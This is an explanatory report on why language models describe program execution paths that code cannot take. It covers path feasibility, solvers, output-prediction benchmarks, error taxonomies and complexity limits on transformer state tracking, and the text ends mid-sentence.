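# Hallucinated execution paths: why language models misjudge what programs do, and what reduces the errors

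## What an execution path is and how a model can get one wrong

A hallucinated execution path is a route through a computer program that a language model describes but the program cannot take. People ask language models such as ChatGPT and Claude to explain code, review changes and look for security holes, which requires working out what a program would do on some input. A model without tools reads the program instead of running it, so its account of a run is a text prediction. It may report a crash that no input can cause, so that someone wastes time checking it, or declare a real crash impossible, so that the bug goes unfixed.

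### A worked example

An execution path is the sequence of statements and branch decisions a program goes through on one run. The Python function below is small enough that we can list every possible path.

```python
def first_byte(n, mode):
    buf = None                        # line 1
    if n > 0:                         # line 2
        buf = bytearray(n)            # line 3
    if mode == "fast" and n > 0:      # line 4
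        return buf[0]                 # line 5
    return 0                          # line 6
```

Here `n` is a whole number, `None` is Python's marker for the absence of a value, and `bytearray(n)` creates a block of `n` zero bytes. Reading `buf[0]` while `buf` is `None` stops the program with an error.

Suppose a model reviews this function and reports that it crashes for n = 0 in fast mode because line 2 skips the allocation and `buf` is still `None` when line 5 tries to read from it. The reported path is 1, 2 (false), 4 (true), 5.

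The tests at lines 2 and 4 are branch conditions. The path condition is the conjunction of all the branch conditions that an input must satisfy for the program to follow a given path. For the reported path it is:

```
not (n > 0)   and   mode == "fast"   and   n > 0
```

The first part requires n to be zero or less, and the last part requires it to be more than zero. No statement between lines 2 and 4 changes n, so the same number would have to meet both requirements, which is impossible. A path is feasible if some input satisfies its condition, and infeasible otherwise. The reported path is infeasible, so the crash cannot happen. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *RepoAudit*, which presents a bug-finding system of that name, that a bug report often counts as valid only if it gives a feasible path from the cause of the bug to its symptom.

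Two branches with two outcomes each make four candidate paths, of which the program can take three.

| Line 2 | Line 4 | Path condition | An input that follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | n > 0 and mode is "fast" | n = 3, "fast" |
| true | false | n > 0 and mode is not "fast" | n = 3, "slow" |
| false | false | n ≤ 0 | n = 0, "fast" |
| false | true | n ≤ 0 and mode is "fast" and n > 0 | none |

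The third row contains the input that the model named. When the program runs on that input, the program state (the values of all variables at one moment of a run) after line 1 is n = 0, mode = "fast", buf = `None`. The conditions on lines 2 and 4 are false, and line 6 returns 0. A list like this, with each statement the program ran and the state after it, is called an execution trace.

Researchers collect traces automatically. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*, modified Python's tracing library to log each statement, the outcome of each branch and the number of each loop iteration. They write a path as a list of pairs (C₁, B₁), …, (Cₙ, Bₙ), where each C is a block of code and each B is the outcome of the branch that ends that block.

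### Why a model writes such a report

Most language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Maharaj, Saxena and Tamilselvam (2026), in *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon*, give the standard formula: the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it,

P(x) = ∏ₜ P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Nothing in the formula evaluates `n > 0`. The model can work out what the program does only while predicting the next token, and it can do a limited amount of computation in each pass. In many real bugs, a variable starts empty, is assigned a value inside a branch and is used further down. The `buf` function has nearly the same text as those bugs, differing only by the characters `and n > 0`, so a bug report is a likely continuation. Once the model has written "buf is still None", every later token is conditional on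 those words, and Maharaj and colleagues describe models that go on to generate justifications for an early mistake. They also claim that the model cannot correct such a mistake, which seems too strong. A model cannot erase a token, but a reasoning model, trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, can go back over its steps and retract one.

This explanation is plausible but unproven, though documented errors fit it. In *To Err is Machine* (2024), Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues show that StarChat, an open model, reported a missing null check in a C function whose second line handled the null case. Among 159 responses in which models of that period explained a null or bounds check, 80 got the check wrong. Those models are now old, but *Beyond True or False* (2026) still found that correct reasoning about vulnerabilities often relied on surface features of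 the code. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), a study of automated program repair, found that models struggled to determine which path a test case takes.

The amount of code matters too. Guo and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet five functions from an open-source project that together contained a real null-pointer crash, and the model reported that almost every pointer in use could be null. Given only one of those functions and asked about a pointer in it, the same model correctly gave the pointer's two possible values and the condition for each. This example covers only one bug, but it suggests that the model can do this analysis and becomes less reliable as the code grows.

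A model with tools can call `first_byte(0, "fast")`, get 0 back, and drop the report. That run settles a claim about that one input, but it is much weaker support for a claim that no input crashes the function, because a run tests only the input it was given.

### Four errors, and a fifth that is not about paths

The false crash report on `buf` describes an infeasible path as if it could happen. In larger programs, models can make the same mistake in less obvious ways. The text editor vim has two functions with the same name, one for the Haiku operating system and one for Windows, and no single build contains both. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that matched the first of two consecutive calls to the Haiku version and the second to the Windows version, and so joined two mutually exclusive paths into one.

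A model can also follow the real path but get a value in the program state wrong. With n = 3 in fast mode, the program goes through lines 1 to 5 and returns 0. A model might follow the same lines and answer 3, because `bytearray([3])`, with brackets, does create a byte of value 3. If a later branch depended on that value, the model would then describe the wrong path too.

Sometimes a model reports code or library behaviour that does not exist. In C, a failed memory allocation returns a null pointer. A model that carried this over to Python could claim that `bytearray(n)` returns `None` when memory runs out and that line 5 then crashes, whereas Python raises an error at line 3 and never reaches line 5. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a C program in which a comment suggested that a function removed an entry altogether, while the function's code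 only took the entry out of an index. The model relied on the comment, treated the entry's memory as freed, and reported that the next line used freed memory. The program did use freed memory, but several lines later and for another reason, so the verdict was correct but the path was wrong. Invention of this kind seems to be less common than misread code and faulty logic, which far outweighed it in *Beyond True or False*.

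In all these cases the model claims that something happens when it does not. The opposite error is the wrongly rejected path, a feasible path that the model declares impossible. Without `and n > 0` in line 4, the program would really crash for n = 0 in fast mode, and a model that replied "line 3 allocates buf before line 5 reads it" would miss the bug. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) gives a real example. A C loop read `str[i]`, and a large enough starting index took the read past the end of the string, but the model declared the access safe because the loop also compared `i` with the length.

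In the rest of the report, a "hallucinated path" is a path that a model attributes to a program but that the program cannot take, either because the path is infeasible or because it depends on code or values that do not exist.

A real bug is not necessarily a security flaw. With the guard deleted, the function does crash, but whether that crash is a vulnerability depends on who controls `n` and `mode` and on what an attacker gains from it. If only the developer's own test script calls the function, a report that labels the crash a vulnerability is correct about the path but wrong about the consequence. Running the code will not expose that mistake, because the crash does occur.

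### How conventional tools check a path

Static analysis tools examine a program's code without running it. They match known patterns or follow data from a source, where a risky value enters the program, to a sink, the operation where it does harm. In the `buf` function, the source is the `None` at line 1 and the sink is the read at line 5. A basic data-flow analysis keeps a set of possible values for each variable and merges the sets where branches rejoin. After line 3, it records that `buf` is either `None` or a block of bytes, but not that the choice depends on `n`. `None` is therefore still in the set at line 5, and the tool issues a warning. *A Survey of Infeasible Path Detection* (Ding, Tan and Liu, 2012) identifies this loss of the correlation between branches as a main source of imprecision. Following each path separately avoids the loss, but each additional independent branch doubles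 the number of paths, so thirty branches produce about a billion paths.

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of concrete inputs to collect path conditions. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) describes an engine that keeps the next statement, a store σ that maps each variable to a value or a symbolic expression, and a formula π of the constraints so far, which starts as "true". An assignment updates σ. A branch on a condition e splits the state in two, one copy with π ∧ e and the other with π ∧ ¬e. If the symbol α stands for n in `first_byte`, line 2 produces one state with α > 0 and another with α ≤ 0 and `buf` still `None`. When the second state takes the true side of line 4, its formula becomes α ≤ 0 ∧ mode = "fast" ∧ α > 0. The engine drops the state if it can establish that no input satisfies the formula.

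An SMT solver, such as the widely used Z3, establishes this by deciding whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can hold together. (SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories; the "theories" add arithmetic and arrays to plain true-or-false logic.) If the constraints are satisfiable, the solver can supply values that satisfy them. In the survey by Baldoni and colleagues, the condition for a failing check is 2(a + b) − 4 = 0 ∧ a ≠ 0 ∧ b = 0, and the solver returns a = 2, b = 0, which a programmer can use as inputs to run the program. For the `buf` report, it would return "unsatisfiable".

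Translating code into a formula is often the harder part. Loops, pointers that share memory and unbounded strings translate badly, and Python adds other difficulties. According to Wang and colleagues, the Python tool CrossHair requires type annotations on every input, which real projects often lack, and PyExSMT cannot handle classes, exceptions or calls to external functions. These limitations are one reason to ask language models about paths. Some systems use both a model and a solver, passing the model's proposed path to the solver.

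### Why no tool gets every path right

No procedure can decide feasibility for every program. The proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a program eventually stops. Suppose a function `halts(p, x)` could always correctly determine whether program p stops on input x. A lecture from Harvey Mudd College gives a counterexample in Python, a function `cant(p)` that loops forever if `halts(p, p)` is true and returns 60 otherwise. Then `cant(cant)` stops exactly when `halts(cant, cant)` returns false, so `halts` cannot exist. If we add a crash after the last statement of any program, the crash lies on a feasible path only if the program stops, so a perfect feasibility checker would solve the halting problem.

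No algorithm can always decide whether even a single given path is feasible. Python's integers have no upper limit, so a branch that tests whether a polynomial equals zero is feasible exactly when the equation has a whole-number solution. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for every polynomial.

Tools therefore approximate which paths are feasible. The checker described in *Applications of Feasible Path Analysis to Program Testing* (Goldberg, Wang and Zimmerman, 1994) returns yes, no or inconclusive. It discards only the paths it can prove infeasible, so it avoids missing real paths but inevitably keeps some false ones.

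Undecidability does not explain errors on a function as simple as `buf`, though. A solver settles that case at once, and tools that get it wrong have skipped that analysis to save time. GCC, a standard C compiler, warns about variables that a program may use before setting them. López-Ibáñez's *Better Uninitialized Warnings*, a 2007 project to improve these warnings, lists the pattern "if (p) set q; f(); if (p) use q;" as a well-known problem, and `buf` has the same pattern. A developer on GCC's mailing list in 2005 thought that most false alarms from this warning had that form.

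Li and colleagues sorted the false alarms that several tools raised on current projects by main cause. Two of their categories concern impossible paths: control flow that the program's structure rules out, and data flow that branch or value constraints rule out. Together these account for 252 of 704 false alarms from CodeQL, a conventional analyser, and 18 of 103 from Claude Code, an AI coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The CodeQL count shows that impossible paths are a common cause of false alarms even when no language model is involved. An AI agent assigned most of the labels, and human review of a sample confirmed about 88% of them. Claude Code's lower share does not show that it judges paths better, because each false alarm received only one cause and the procedure checked for some other causes first.

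### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a program contains 10 real bugs, and a tool files 8 reports, of which 6 are right and 2 are false positives, meaning reported bugs that are not there. Precision is the share of reports that are right, 6/8 or 75%. Recall is the share of real bugs found, 6/10 or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67.

Hallucinated paths lower precision, and wrongly rejected paths lower recall. On real projects, only precision is easy to measure. RepoAudit filed 51 reports on 15 projects, and 40 were true bugs, so its precision was 78.43%. Its recall is unknown because nobody knows how many bugs those projects contain.

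F1 can also make a poor model look better than it is. If half the functions in a test set are vulnerable, a model that always answers "vulnerable" has 50% precision, 100% recall, and an F1 of 0.67, the same as the tool above. Steenhoek and colleagues avoided F1 for this reason and used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of vulnerable functions and the share of safe functions that a model classifies correctly. The model that always answers "vulnerable" has a balanced accuracy of 50%, no better than random guessing.

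## Experiments on predicting a program's output

The most direct way to test whether a model can follow a program is to give it the code and an input, ask it to predict the output without tools, and compare its answer with a real run. For example, the question could be what `first_byte(3, "fast")` returns, and the right answer is 0. Because the input is fixed, the program takes only one path. This makes the task easier in one respect than checking a bug report, where the model has to work out whether any input could reach a particular line.

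Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) created *CRUXEval*, a widely used version of this test. They had the open model Code Llama 34B write about 102,000 small Python functions with inputs, ran the functions to record the outputs, and kept 800 functions of 3 to 13 lines. They filtered out functions that required heavy arithmetic or raised errors, because they wanted questions that a good programmer could answer in about a minute without notes. GPT-4, the strongest model they tried, predicted 63% of the outputs correctly when it answered directly and 81% when it first wrote out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought.

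GPT-4 got the following function wrong, shown here in a slightly rewritten but equivalent form:

```python
def extend(items):
    start = 1 - len(items)
    for i in range(start, 0):
        items.append(items[i])
    return items
```

For the list [2, 6, 1, 3, 1], the loop runs four times, with i going from −4 to −1, and a negative index counts from the end of the list. GPT-4 answered [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 1, 3, 1], which is what the function would return if it copied the last four elements of the original list. This answer is consistent with the correct execution path but not with the correct program state, because the list grows on every pass. By the second pass, `items[-3]` is 3 instead of 1, and the function actually returns [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6].

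### Scores in 2026

The original CRUXEval questions no longer separate the leading models. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) reported 99% accuracy for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. (Meta's Code World Model, which learned from execution traces, scored 85% in *Debugging code world models* (2026).) Spiess and colleagues then made ten new inputs for each of 684 functions. Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%, but GPT-5.2 fell to 80% and predicted all ten outputs correctly for only 56% of the functions.

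GPT-5.2's score also fell to about 76% on the original inputs when the researchers renamed the variables or rewrote the code without changing what it does. This pattern is consistent with the model having memorised the published questions, which have been online since January 2024, but Spiess and colleagues did not test for that. They also used each provider's default settings, which may allow different amounts of reasoning, so their results are weak evidence about which model is better at following code.

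Their results on crashes bear more directly on bug reports. The CRUXEval prompt asks for an output value and does not mention exceptions, the errors that stop a Python program. On new inputs that made a function crash, GPT-5.2 predicted the right exception only 15% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 49%. After the researchers added a sentence and an example about exceptions to the prompt, the two models reached 81% and 98%. But when the researchers used a fuller version of this warning on inputs that run normally, GPT-5.2 wrongly predicted an exception in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right.

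Longer runs are still hard to predict. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) covers 400 cases, mostly from programming contests, each with one input that causes a short run and another that causes a longer one. In one case, the program loops over a string of zeros and ones that has 5 characters in the short run and 1,002 in the long one. The researchers also stopped the long run inside the loop and just after it, and asked models for the values of several variables at each point.

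| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | State inside the loop | State after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |

The first four rows show models with their reasoning set to high. On the Python programs, switching these models from the short input to the long one turned 339 right answers into wrong ones and only 26 wrong answers into right ones. The longer inputs also change which branches the program takes and how large the numbers get, so the length of the run may not be the only cause. The questions about state are harder partly because one wrong value makes the whole answer wrong. The models did worst on a routine from NetworkX,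 a Python library for analysing networks, where the best model answered 6 of 120 questions correctly. That is only one routine, but it is closer to everyday software than contest programs are.

### Tests of the path itself

*Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces REval, a benchmark that tests whether models can predict a program's execution path as well as its output. Models must also predict whether a given line runs, what value and type a variable has after that line, and which line runs next. GPT-4-Turbo, the best of 15 models, predicted 82.6% of outputs correctly but only 57.7% of next lines. The averages across all the models were 61.8% for outputs and 19.4% for next lines.

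One REval question uses a function that finds the largest prime factor of a number and calls it on 15. The model has to name the line that runs immediately after a line inside the loop updates the variable `largest`. The update happens when the loop counter is 3 or 5, and the counter goes up to 15, so the program returns to the top of the loop. GPT-3.5-Turbo and CodeLlama 34B instead chose the `return` statement below the loop.

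*CoCoNUT* (Beger and Dutta, 2025) asked models to list the number of every line that runs, in order. It used 161 short problems from HumanEval, a common test of code writing. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave a correct list for every test input on 47% of the problems. The stronger models became much less accurate once a run went beyond about 25 lines, and some models followed the wrong path into an endless loop. On separate programs with recursion (functions that call themselves) or parallel execution, no model averaged above 5%. These are 2024 models, and the reasoning models in the table above would probably do much better.

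Beger and Dutta also compared writing code with tracing it. Llama 3.1 70B solved about 80% of the HumanEval problems, but it had trouble tracing the solutions to different problems from the ones it had trouble solving. A model's ability to write a function therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether it can predict that function's output on a given input.

### What goes wrong in reasoning models

Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, read the models' written reasoning to find out why they predict wrong outputs. They used 427 Python programs, 164 from an extended version of HumanEval and 263 medium or hard ones from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. Each program had 12 inputs: five regular inputs, five edge cases (such as empty lists or the largest allowed numbers) and two invalid inputs that make the program fail. DeepSeek-R1,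 o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet each predicted the result for every input, for a total of 20,496 predictions.

Accuracy ranged from about 85% to 98%, depending on the model, the collection and the kind of input. The models failed on 503 of 8,540 regular inputs and 921 of 8,540 edge inputs, nearly twice as many. They also failed on 292 of 3,416 invalid inputs, which they only had to recognise as invalid.

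Three of the researchers independently labelled the failures on regular and edge inputs, and the other three reviewed the labels. They arrived at nine types of error. Adding up their counts for the four models gives 1,400 failures:

| Type of error | Failures | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 670 | Got arithmetic, a number conversion or a count wrong |
| Indexing | 127 | Used the wrong elements or the wrong loop range |
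| Misreported output | 116 | Reached the right result, then wrote down another |
| Skipped statements | 113 | Left out steps the program performs |
| Unchecked logic | 99 | Relied on a plausible claim without checking it |
| Misread input | 97 | Read the input or its length wrongly |
| Control flow | 89 | Judged an `if` or loop condition wrongly |
| Built-in functions | 55 | Misjudged what a standard Python function does |
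| Hallucination | 34 | Invented a value or an error message |

In a typical computation error, Gemini calculated 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 instead of 8 and carried the mistake into later steps. In another case, it reached the correct string "aaayyyaba" but reported "aaayyyaab". Some questions were unreasonable, such as one about a program that computes an MD5 hash, a scrambled fingerprint of its input that nobody would work out by hand.

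The most relevant case is a loop over `range(-11, 0, -1)`. The loop counts down from −11, which is already below the stop value of 0, so Python never runs the loop body. Claude hallucinated an execution path, describing the loop as running for −11, −10 and so on up to −1.

Abdollahi and colleagues classify this case as an indexing error, so the 89 control-flow errors undercount wrong paths. Skipped statements also depart from the real path. But even with all the indexing errors and skipped statements included, the total is 329, less than half the number of computation errors. On short programs with a known input, the models seem to get values wrong more often than they invent paths.

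This may not carry over to bug finding. The edge inputs deliberately included very large numbers, and they accounted for 479 of the 670 computation errors. The prompt also included an instruction to pay attention to branches and loops, which people asking for a code review may leave out. An arithmetic mistake can also lead a model to follow the wrong branch a few lines later, and the label may then record the arithmetic mistake rather than the wrong branch.

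### Simple programs and long runs

Abdollahi and colleagues also found that the programs the models failed on were, on average, structurally simpler than the ones they solved. Cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of branch decisions in the code plus one, averaged 2.78 for the failed programs and 4.10 for the solved ones. The number of lines made no significant difference.

One possible explanation is that cyclomatic complexity counts branches in the source code, not the steps in a run. A short loop that multiplies large numbers a thousand times has a complexity of only 2. Other experiments show that models lose accuracy over many simple steps. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026), the average accuracy of 15 models on arithmetic procedures fell from 63% for 5 steps to 20% for 95 steps. Accuracy fell further when a step needed a value from several steps back. *An Experiment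 on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines* (2026) found a marked drop in accuracy after about 20 steps when models simulated Turing machines, abstract computers that read and write symbols according to a fixed table of rules.

The finding is shaky, however. The average complexity of the two collections implies an average of about 4.3 for all 427 programs, which is higher than the figure for either group, so the comparison may use a different set of programs or a different way of counting. There is also weak evidence for the opposite pattern, since the failure rate was 8.7% on the LiveCodeBench programs, which have more branches, and 7.7% on the HumanEval ones, counting regular and edge inputs. A safer conclusion is that the number of branches is a poor predictor of failure. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* supports this, having found no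 consistent link between cyclomatic complexity and errors.

The same benchmark gives only weak evidence that the length of a run matters by itself. After the researchers adjusted for the model and the kind of question, each doubling of the run's length raised the odds of an error by about 5%, an estimate compatible with no effect. The kind of question already separates short runs from long ones. Models may sometimes avoid a long simulation by finding a formula for the result or recognising a familiar algorithm.

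### Correcting one calculation

Since computation errors were so common, Abdollahi and colleagues tested whether a tool could fix them. They took 439 of these failures, found the step where each model had miscalculated, and wrote a short Python expression for the correct calculation. They ran the expression, gave the model the result and the correct part of its reasoning, and asked it to finish. Wrong answers fell from 439 to 181.

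People did the difficult part here, since they knew that the answer was wrong, located the mistake and wrote the right calculation. A model working alone would have to identify which of its steps needed checking, so the result is not evidence about an unaided model. The researchers also compared the new answers with the original failures, not with a second attempt without the tool, so some of the corrected cases might have come right anyway.

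A calculator would not have been enough in the remaining 181 cases, because the models got the output wrong even with the correct value. They failed to use it properly, handled a later loop or branch incorrectly, or made a new mistake.

### Predicting the output of a model's own code

In *ReMind*, Gao, Peng and Ren (2025) asked what weakens a model's step-by-step deduction about code. They had GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and two settings of OpenAI's o1 write solutions to the same problems, and kept only the 480 problems that all of them solved. Each model then predicted the outputs of its own programs and the other models' programs.

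All the models sometimes mispredicted the output of code they had written correctly. On the HumanEval problems, accuracy on their own code ranged from 55.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 97.4% for o1 with high reasoning effort. On the harder LiveCodeBench problems, the same two models scored 42.1% and 64.0%. The scoring was stricter than that of Abdollahi and colleagues, who reported much higher accuracy. A program counted as correct only if the model predicted the output of every test case correctly. LiveCodeBench programs had 14.6 test cases on average, so if errors were independent, a model that was right on 97% of test cases would score about 64%.

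The models also did worse on other models' code than on their own. DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.5% on its own HumanEval programs and between 48.7% and 55.3% on other models' programs, although all the programs were correct solutions to the same problems. When it first rewrote those programs in its own style, its average on them rose from about 53% to 58%. Unfamiliar style seems to explain some of the gap, though rewriting can also introduce mistakes.

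Training may narrow the gap between how well models write code and how well they predict its output. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) reports that models trained on both tasks can reliably predict what their own programs do.

Gao and colleagues describe a clear example of a hallucinated path. DeepSeek-V3 had written a function that counts the numbers in a list that are greater than 10 and have an odd first and last digit. The function tests `num > 10` first, then takes the absolute value to read the digits. For a list containing −33, the model applied the absolute value too early, treated the test as true, and predicted a count of 4 instead of 3. The program cannot follow that path, because −33 is not greater than 10.

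The paper's remedy, also called ReMind, uses the model in three roles. In the first, the model rewrites the program in several ways. In the second, it traces the original and rewritten versions step by step. In the third, it compares the traces with a control-flow graph, a map of which statements can follow which, and sends corrections back. Ordinary software builds the graph from the code without running it. The graph does not show whether each condition is true, so the model still has to work out that −33 is not greater than 10.

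ReMind produced large gains for most of the models. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 77.7% on the LiveCodeBench programs, compared with 54.5% using the best of three other prompting methods. GPT-4o-mini gained only about 8 points on LiveCodeBench, which suggests that ReMind needs a model that can already trace code fairly well. For DeepSeek-V3 on its own LiveCodeBench programs, accuracy was 70.1% with the full method, 58.0% without the rewriting, 54.9% without the comparison against the graph, and 48.8% without either. ReMind needs about five model calls per question, but a rival method that used slightly more calls gained much less, so extra computation alone probably does not explain the improvement.

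### Right outputs by wrong routes

Every feasible path through `first_byte` returns 0, so a model could wrongly claim that `first_byte(3, "fast")` skips line 3 and ends at line 6 and still predict the correct output. The model would pass an output test, but a reviewer who relied on its explanation would misunderstand what the program does.

A later step in a trace can also erase the effect of an earlier mistake. Gao and colleagues describe a function that finds the smallest sum of consecutive numbers in a list and stores the smallest sum so far, starting from infinity. The first number was 100, and DeepSeek-V3 judged the test "100 is less than infinity" to be false, so it took the wrong branch and left the stored value at infinity. The next sum was −33, which would have replaced either value, so the mistake had no further effect. The model got the final output wrong only because it made another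 mistake later.

Chen and colleagues designed a consistency score to detect this kind of mismatch. They put REval's four questions in order: whether the line runs, what value the variable has, which line comes next, and what the program outputs. A model gets full credit for four right answers, partial credit if it answers the first few correctly and the rest wrongly, and nothing if a right answer follows a wrong one. GPT-4-Turbo scored 42.5 out of 100, even though it predicted 82.6% of outputs correctly. The score cannot prove that the model reached a particular output through faulty reasoning, because the questions are separate and the model may have reasoned differently each time.

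Abdollahi and colleagues labelled only the reasoning behind wrong answers, so their set of 1,400 failures excludes cases where a model described a path the program did not take but still predicted the right output.

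## Theory of state tracking, and tests on models trained on execution traces

To know which branch a program takes, a model has to know the values of the variables at that point. State tracking means working out those values from a starting state and a sequence of updates. Theorists have proved, subject to one unproved assumption, that a standard language model cannot track state for programs of every length unless it writes out intermediate steps. The proof helps explain why a chain of thought is useful, but not why models make mistakes on ten-line programs. Experiments on a model that Meta trained on execution traces show in more detail where a simulated run goes wrong.

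### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Most language models are transformers, which pass all the tokens of a text through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, all positions update their numbers at the same time, using information from earlier positions. Each layer needs the output of the layer below it, so the number of layers limits how many operations the model can do one after another. A program with a thousand updates gives the model more work to do in parallel than a program with ten, but the model has the same number of consecutive steps for both.

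Complexity theorists describe this kind of computation with circuits, which are networks of gates that take bits as input. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by constant-depth circuits whose number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. The gates can be AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates, which output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) builds on a 2023 proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proof lets the precision of the model's numbers grow with the logarithm of the text's length, a more generous assumption than the fixed precision of real models.

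The class NC¹ allows somewhat more consecutive work. Its gates have at most two inputs, but circuit depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. If NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, a transformer cannot solve them in one pass.

### Five variables in changing order

The standard candidate for such a problem is keeping track of five items while someone rearranges them. Mathematicians call the set of all 120 possible rearrangements S₅. In Python, the problem looks like this:

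```python
a, b, c, d, e = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
a, b, c, d, e = c, e, b, a, d    # now 3, 5, 2, 1, 4
a, b, c, d, e = e, b, c, d, a    # now 4, 5, 2, 1, 3
a, b, c, d, e = b, e, a, c, d    # now 5, 3, 4, 2, 1
```

Python reads all five values on the right before it changes any variable on the left. The task is to give the final values after any number of these lines. The code has no branches, but if the next line were `if a > b`, a model that had tracked the values incorrectly could predict the wrong branch.

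The order of the lines matters. Swapping the last two lines would make the program end with 1, 4, 3, 2, 5. Some state tracking is easier because order makes no difference. When a program repeats `on = not on`, the final value depends only on whether the number of repetitions is odd or even, and a constant-depth circuit with threshold gates can count the repetitions.

A circuit with logarithmic depth can solve the S₅ problem by combining lines in pairs. For example, the last two lines above have the same effect as the single line `a, b, c, d, e = b, a, e, c, d`. Each round of combining neighbours halves the number of lines, so 128 lines become one after seven rounds. Doubling the program's length adds only one round, so the problem is in NC¹.

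In 1989 David Barrington proved that the S₅ problem is also complete for NC¹, which means that very simple circuits can translate every other problem in NC¹ into it. If one transformer could give the right final values for every program of this kind, however long, in a single pass, then TC⁰ would contain the S₅ problem and, through these translations, all of NC¹. The two classes would then be the same, so if they are different, no such transformer exists. These programs are ordinary Python, so the same limit applies to predicting what Python code does in general.

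Recurrent neural networks, an older design, avoid the limit because they update a stored state once for every token, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text. Merrill and colleagues proved that the common versions of state-space models such as Mamba are confined to TC⁰ as well, although these models also carry a state forward and their designers hoped for the same advantage. In their experiments, neither transformers nor state-space models with a fixed number of layers learned to compose permutations of five items, but a recurrent network with one layer did. Transformers and state-space models also did worse than recurrent networks on some easier tracking problems that no known theorem prevents them from solving, so what a model could compute in principle only roughly predicts what it learns in training.

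### The assumption that the two classes differ

Complexity theorists widely believe that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, but this still appears to be unproven in December 2026. Merrill and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had proved that even one problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC⁰.

Apparently no one has yet proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, although AI systems have since settled many open questions in this field. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list on the website of the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, covers results that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced by October 7. None of its 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science separates TC⁰ from NC¹. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a September study of when transformers can succeed without a chain of thought, still assumes that a close relative of the S₅ problem is hard.

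In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a major result about algebraic circuits, which add and multiply numbers. TC⁰ and NC¹ concern circuits that operate on bits, which can use tricks that algebraic circuits cannot. Fortnow wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, that the result does not provide a technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

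A proof that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ would make the limit on transformers unconditional. It would not change what to expect from a model on a short program, because the limit concerns arbitrarily long inputs.

### How a chain of thought lifts the limit

The limit applies to a single pass, but the model makes a new pass for every token it writes. Each pass can use the tokens from earlier passes, so the number of consecutive steps grows with the number of tokens it writes.

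For the S₅ problem, the model can write the five values after every line. To process the next line, it finds that line, reads the last five values it wrote, and rearranges them. This takes about the same computation at line 1,000 as at line 2, and a fixed number of layers can do it. The chain of thought has to grow with the program, though. A model that always wrote ten tokens before answering would perform ten TC⁰ computations in a row, and the combined computation would still be in TC⁰.

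This is consistent with GPT-4's higher score on CRUXEval when it used a chain of thought. But the theorem does not show that a chain of thought is necessary for programs as short as CRUXEval's.

### Why the theorem does not explain errors on short programs

The theorem rules out a transformer that tracks S₅ correctly at every length. But for any maximum length, a large enough circuit of constant depth can solve the problem, if necessary by storing every answer in a table. The pairing method needs a far smaller circuit. It takes only seven rounds for 128 lines, so a model that could carry out each round in a few layers could track all 128 lines in a few dozen layers, without writing out intermediate steps. The theory allows this, although training may not produce such a model.

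The basic theorem concerns the worst case, so it would hold even if a transformer failed on only a handful of strange programs. *Ceiling of a Task* proves that the problem is hard on average, but under the stronger assumption that constant-depth circuits fail at every sufficiently large length, not just at infinitely many lengths. This result also holds only for sufficiently large lengths, and the proof does not establish whether that means a hundred lines or a billion.

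Many of the errors in the previous section also came from reasoning models that had written out long chains of steps. DeepSeek-V3 treated −33 as greater than 10, although a single pass is easily enough to make that one comparison. Errors like this more likely come from what the model learned and how it represents values.

### How small errors add up

Another common explanation for failures on long runs is that small errors accumulate. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened before. The probability that it gets all n steps right is then pⁿ:

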